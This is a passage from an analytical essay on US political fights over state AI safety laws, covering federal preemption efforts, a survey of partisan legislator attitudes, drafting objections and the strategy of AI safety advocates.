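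Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a milder replacement law in May, before any court had ruled. Federal pressure continued on 1 July, when the FTC proposed a statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC, the privacy group, replied that the FTC had no such power. Colorado had already replaced the law at the centre of the proposal, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

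In August the Justice Department also supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Trump had signed a federal law against publishing such images, so doubt about the harm doesn't explain the filing well, and neither does hostility to diversity policy. A wish to shield companies from state rules explains it better.

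### The three-year freeze

The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026 was narrower than the 2025 moratorium. For three years it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but states could still have regulated how people use one. According to Roll Call, California would have lost its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. Federal duties that state attorneys general could enforce would have replaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

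Developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. A 30-day violation could have cost $30 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

Safety groups opposed the draft anyway. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. It would be a mistake to count these groups as opponents of safety rules, because they support them.

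Trahan moved towards these critics in November. She called for "floor preemption" in the FRONTIER Act, which would let stricter state safety laws stand, Broadband Breakfast reported. Companies would still have to comply with laws that differ from state to state.

### How AI became partisan

A survey from before ChatGPT helps separate older political attitudes from the effects of the AI boom. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of 129 state legislators from 44 states, conducted in late 2021 and early 2022. Sixty-five per cent thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed more about how to regulate it.

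| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67 per cent | 38 per cent |
| Prefer less formal government oversight | 33 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Risks of police use of AI outweigh the benefits | 51 per cent | 18 per cent |

Republicans also ranked private companies much higher among the groups legislators should listen to. The investment boom cannot have caused these differences, because the survey predates it. A general dislike of formal regulation is therefore a separate cause of some Republican resistance. However, the survey is small. Only about 2 per cent of invited legislators took part, and Republicans were over-represented.

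Jacobson and colleagues also followed four state measures from 2019 to 2022.

- Idaho's Republican legislature voted unanimously to open the risk-assessment software used in bail decisions to public inspection. The sponsor had first dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias.
- Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race.
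- Colorado's law on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, with ten insurance associations opposing it or asking for major changes.
- A year later, Colorado's limits on facial recognition won more Republican votes, although they paused new purchases by police and schools. Six academics supported the bill, and only two industry witnesses opposed it.

On this evidence, AI became partisan when a bill tied it to an old dispute, such as one over race, imposed stricter duties, or set business groups against civil rights groups. But businesses did not always oppose regulation. The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, helped draft the Idaho bill because the software threatened its members' business.

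All four of these measures became law, so they cannot show how often partisanship kills a bill, and none concerned catastrophic risk. They suggest that a frontier safety bill should lose Republican votes as its duties grow stronger, but California's SB 1047 lost votes as it grew weaker. Organised lobbying, which Jacobson and colleagues expected to increase, fits that pattern better than partisanship does.

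The change of president explains federal decisions better than state ones. Polis, a Democrat, asked Congress to limit state AI rules in May 2024, eight months before Trump returned to office. Newsom and Hochul, also Democrats, vetoed or weakened safety bills, while Republican governors defied Trump over preemption. The Trump administration also has not opposed every kind of control. In November 2026 the Justice Department set up another task force, this time to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

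### Doubts about the danger and the drafting

Frazier and Thierer complain that many state bills address "hypothetical concerns". People who object for this reason should at least accept rules against harms that have already happened. Frazier and Thierer agree that suicides linked to chatbots and the spread of deepfakes deserve attention, but they argue that existing law covers much of the harm. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked new state laws on those harms too, so doubt about future catastrophes cannot explain its breadth.

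People can doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe without opposing regulation. The AI Now Institute, for instance, is wary of talk of extinction but also criticises voluntary measures. Scepticism about catastrophe weakens the case for testing whether AI models can help make biological weapons, but people need a further reason to oppose regulation in general.

Some objections to how a bill is drafted have merit regardless of who makes them. Frazier and Thierer point out that nobody has settled what "reasonable care" means in developing a model, and that trial courts would have to decide. They add that open-source developers seldom have the resources to deal with complex rules. Meta, which warned that SB 1047 would discourage the release of open models, had partly commercial reasons for raising that objection. But a university researcher who uses a free model has no revenue to protect and may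 object just as strongly.

If drafting were the main problem, better drafting should remove most of the opposition. It removed some in California, where trade associations softened their position on SB 53 but still wanted changes. A complete rewrite of Colorado's law did not end the federal campaign. But that campaign also targeted other states, so the fact that it continued doesn't prove that the complaints about the law's wording were insincere.

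### Did safety advocates bring it on themselves?

Leicht partly blames AI safety advocates for the opposition. In 2023 they briefed leaders such as Rishi Sunak, who knew little about AI and welcomed expert help, so the advocates could explain the technology and its dangers together. This stopped working once politicians had heard other views or thought they understood AI.

Leicht traces the problem to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Much of the AI safety field grew from it. Its leaders chose to persuade elites and built little support among voters. By 2025, many Republicans saw AI safety as a Biden-era policy, while Democrats did not care enough to defend it. The fight over SB 1047 had also made it easy to look up which side an expert was on. Leicht warns advocates against simply renaming safety "security", and against joining broad coalitions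 or backing state bills that would make them more enemies.

The defeat of the moratorium partly counters Leicht's account. The Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals all opposed the moratorium, and their broad coalition helped preserve the states' power to pass laws on frontier AI. The kind of state campaign that Leicht had advised against then got SB 53 passed. His account also applies poorly outside the United States, since France turned against binding rules for general-purpose models before the fight over SB 1047 had begun.

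But the coalition's victory also supports Leicht's complaint that safety advocates lack political strength of their own, since they won partly because the moratorium also threatened other groups' causes. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, written from a safety perspective, objects that the deal between Cruz and Blackburn would still have banned anything that helped "where it counts". If Cruz had given Blackburn stronger protection for child-safety laws, the moratorium might have passed and blocked state rules on catastrophic risk.

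### Separate causes and channels

In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Schneier (2025) attributes the preemption campaign to "conservative ideology, cash, and China". He treats the patchwork argument as a convenient way for companies to pursue what they already wanted. Most of the other explanations are also partly independent of money and rivalry, though money and rivalry partly work through them.

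| Explanation | Part that is independent | Part that works as a channel |
|---|---|---|
| Change of president | Trump would probably have repealed many of Biden's policies anyway | Investors and executives gained direct access to the White House |
| Dislike of regulation | The party gap existed before the AI boom | Companies can find legislators who already agree with them |
| Hostility to "woke AI" | It supplied the legal argument against Colorado | xAI brought the lawsuit |
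| Doubt about the risks | Some sceptics have no stake in the industry | Companies can use uncertainty to argue for delay |
| Drafting and open models | Vague duties burden researchers and volunteers too | Meta had a business model to protect |
| Conflicting state laws | Incompatible audits would waste money | Companies and officials used the argument to seek lighter rules and a lead over China |
| Safety advocates' strategy | Reliance on elites left them with few voters | Well-funded opponents faced little organised resistance |

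Dislike of regulation and hostility to diversity policy are the strongest alternatives to the economic and strategic explanations, because both have roots outside the AI industry. The argument against a patchwork of differing rules is mainly a way to pursue those economic and strategic interests, since its most powerful users wanted light rules as well as uniform ones. Their self-interest doesn't make the argument false. For example, a company that complains about ten incompatible audits to protect its profits may still be right that one good audit would be enough.
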